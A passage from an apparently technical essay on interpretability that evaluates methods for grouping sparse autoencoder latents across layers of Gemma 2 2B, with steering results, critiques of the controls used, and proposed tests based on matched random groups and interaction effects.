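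Hoang and colleagues chose their groups by task and at a single layer. The groups in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* are closer to those considered earlier, because they link latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers ran a short prompt through the model and used a separate SAE for each layer, keeping the strongest latents at every token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each connected set as a group.

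Removing the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Across ten countries, changing the country succeeded in 96% of cases, changing the fact asked about in 93%, and changing both in 90%. Using only the most influential latent from each group lowered these rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. The method worked less well for verb transformations, such as past tense or synonym, where the three rates were 48%, 23% and 19%.

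These results show that the groups contain latents the model uses, but they are weaker evidence for the groups' boundaries. In a prompt of a few dozen tokens, two latents that fire only on "China" are almost perfectly correlated, whatever each represents. The researchers also chose among the groups partly based on the effects of removing them. The comparison with a single latent favours the group because removing a group changes more of the model than removing one latent. A set of equally active latents from outside the group would be a fairer control.

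Automatic grouping may also be too crude to explain a particular computation. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering transcoder latents by their decoder vectors and by their links in the attribution graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They instead grouped latents by hand, according to the role each played on the prompt. For example, they grouped three latents for "digital" in a prompt about an acronym because only the word's first letter mattered.

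A test of groups from a pooled dictionary would need stricter controls. The random groups should have layer profiles similar to the original group's, because a change at an early layer passes through more of the model. Some should also be active on the same kind of text as the original group. If removing the "contracts" cluster harms predictions on contracts no more than removing other latents that are equally active there, the cluster's boundaries have no special importance for the model.

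Researchers could also apply Poduval and colleagues' interaction measure to the members of a group. Suppose two latents can each substitute for the other, so that removing either alone raises the loss by 0.01 but removing both raises it by 0.10. The interaction is 0.08, the increase beyond the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the model uses them together. If the separate effects just add up, the group may be only a convenient list of latents that each matter separately. Researchers would again need matched random groups for comparison, because unrelated latents can interact too.
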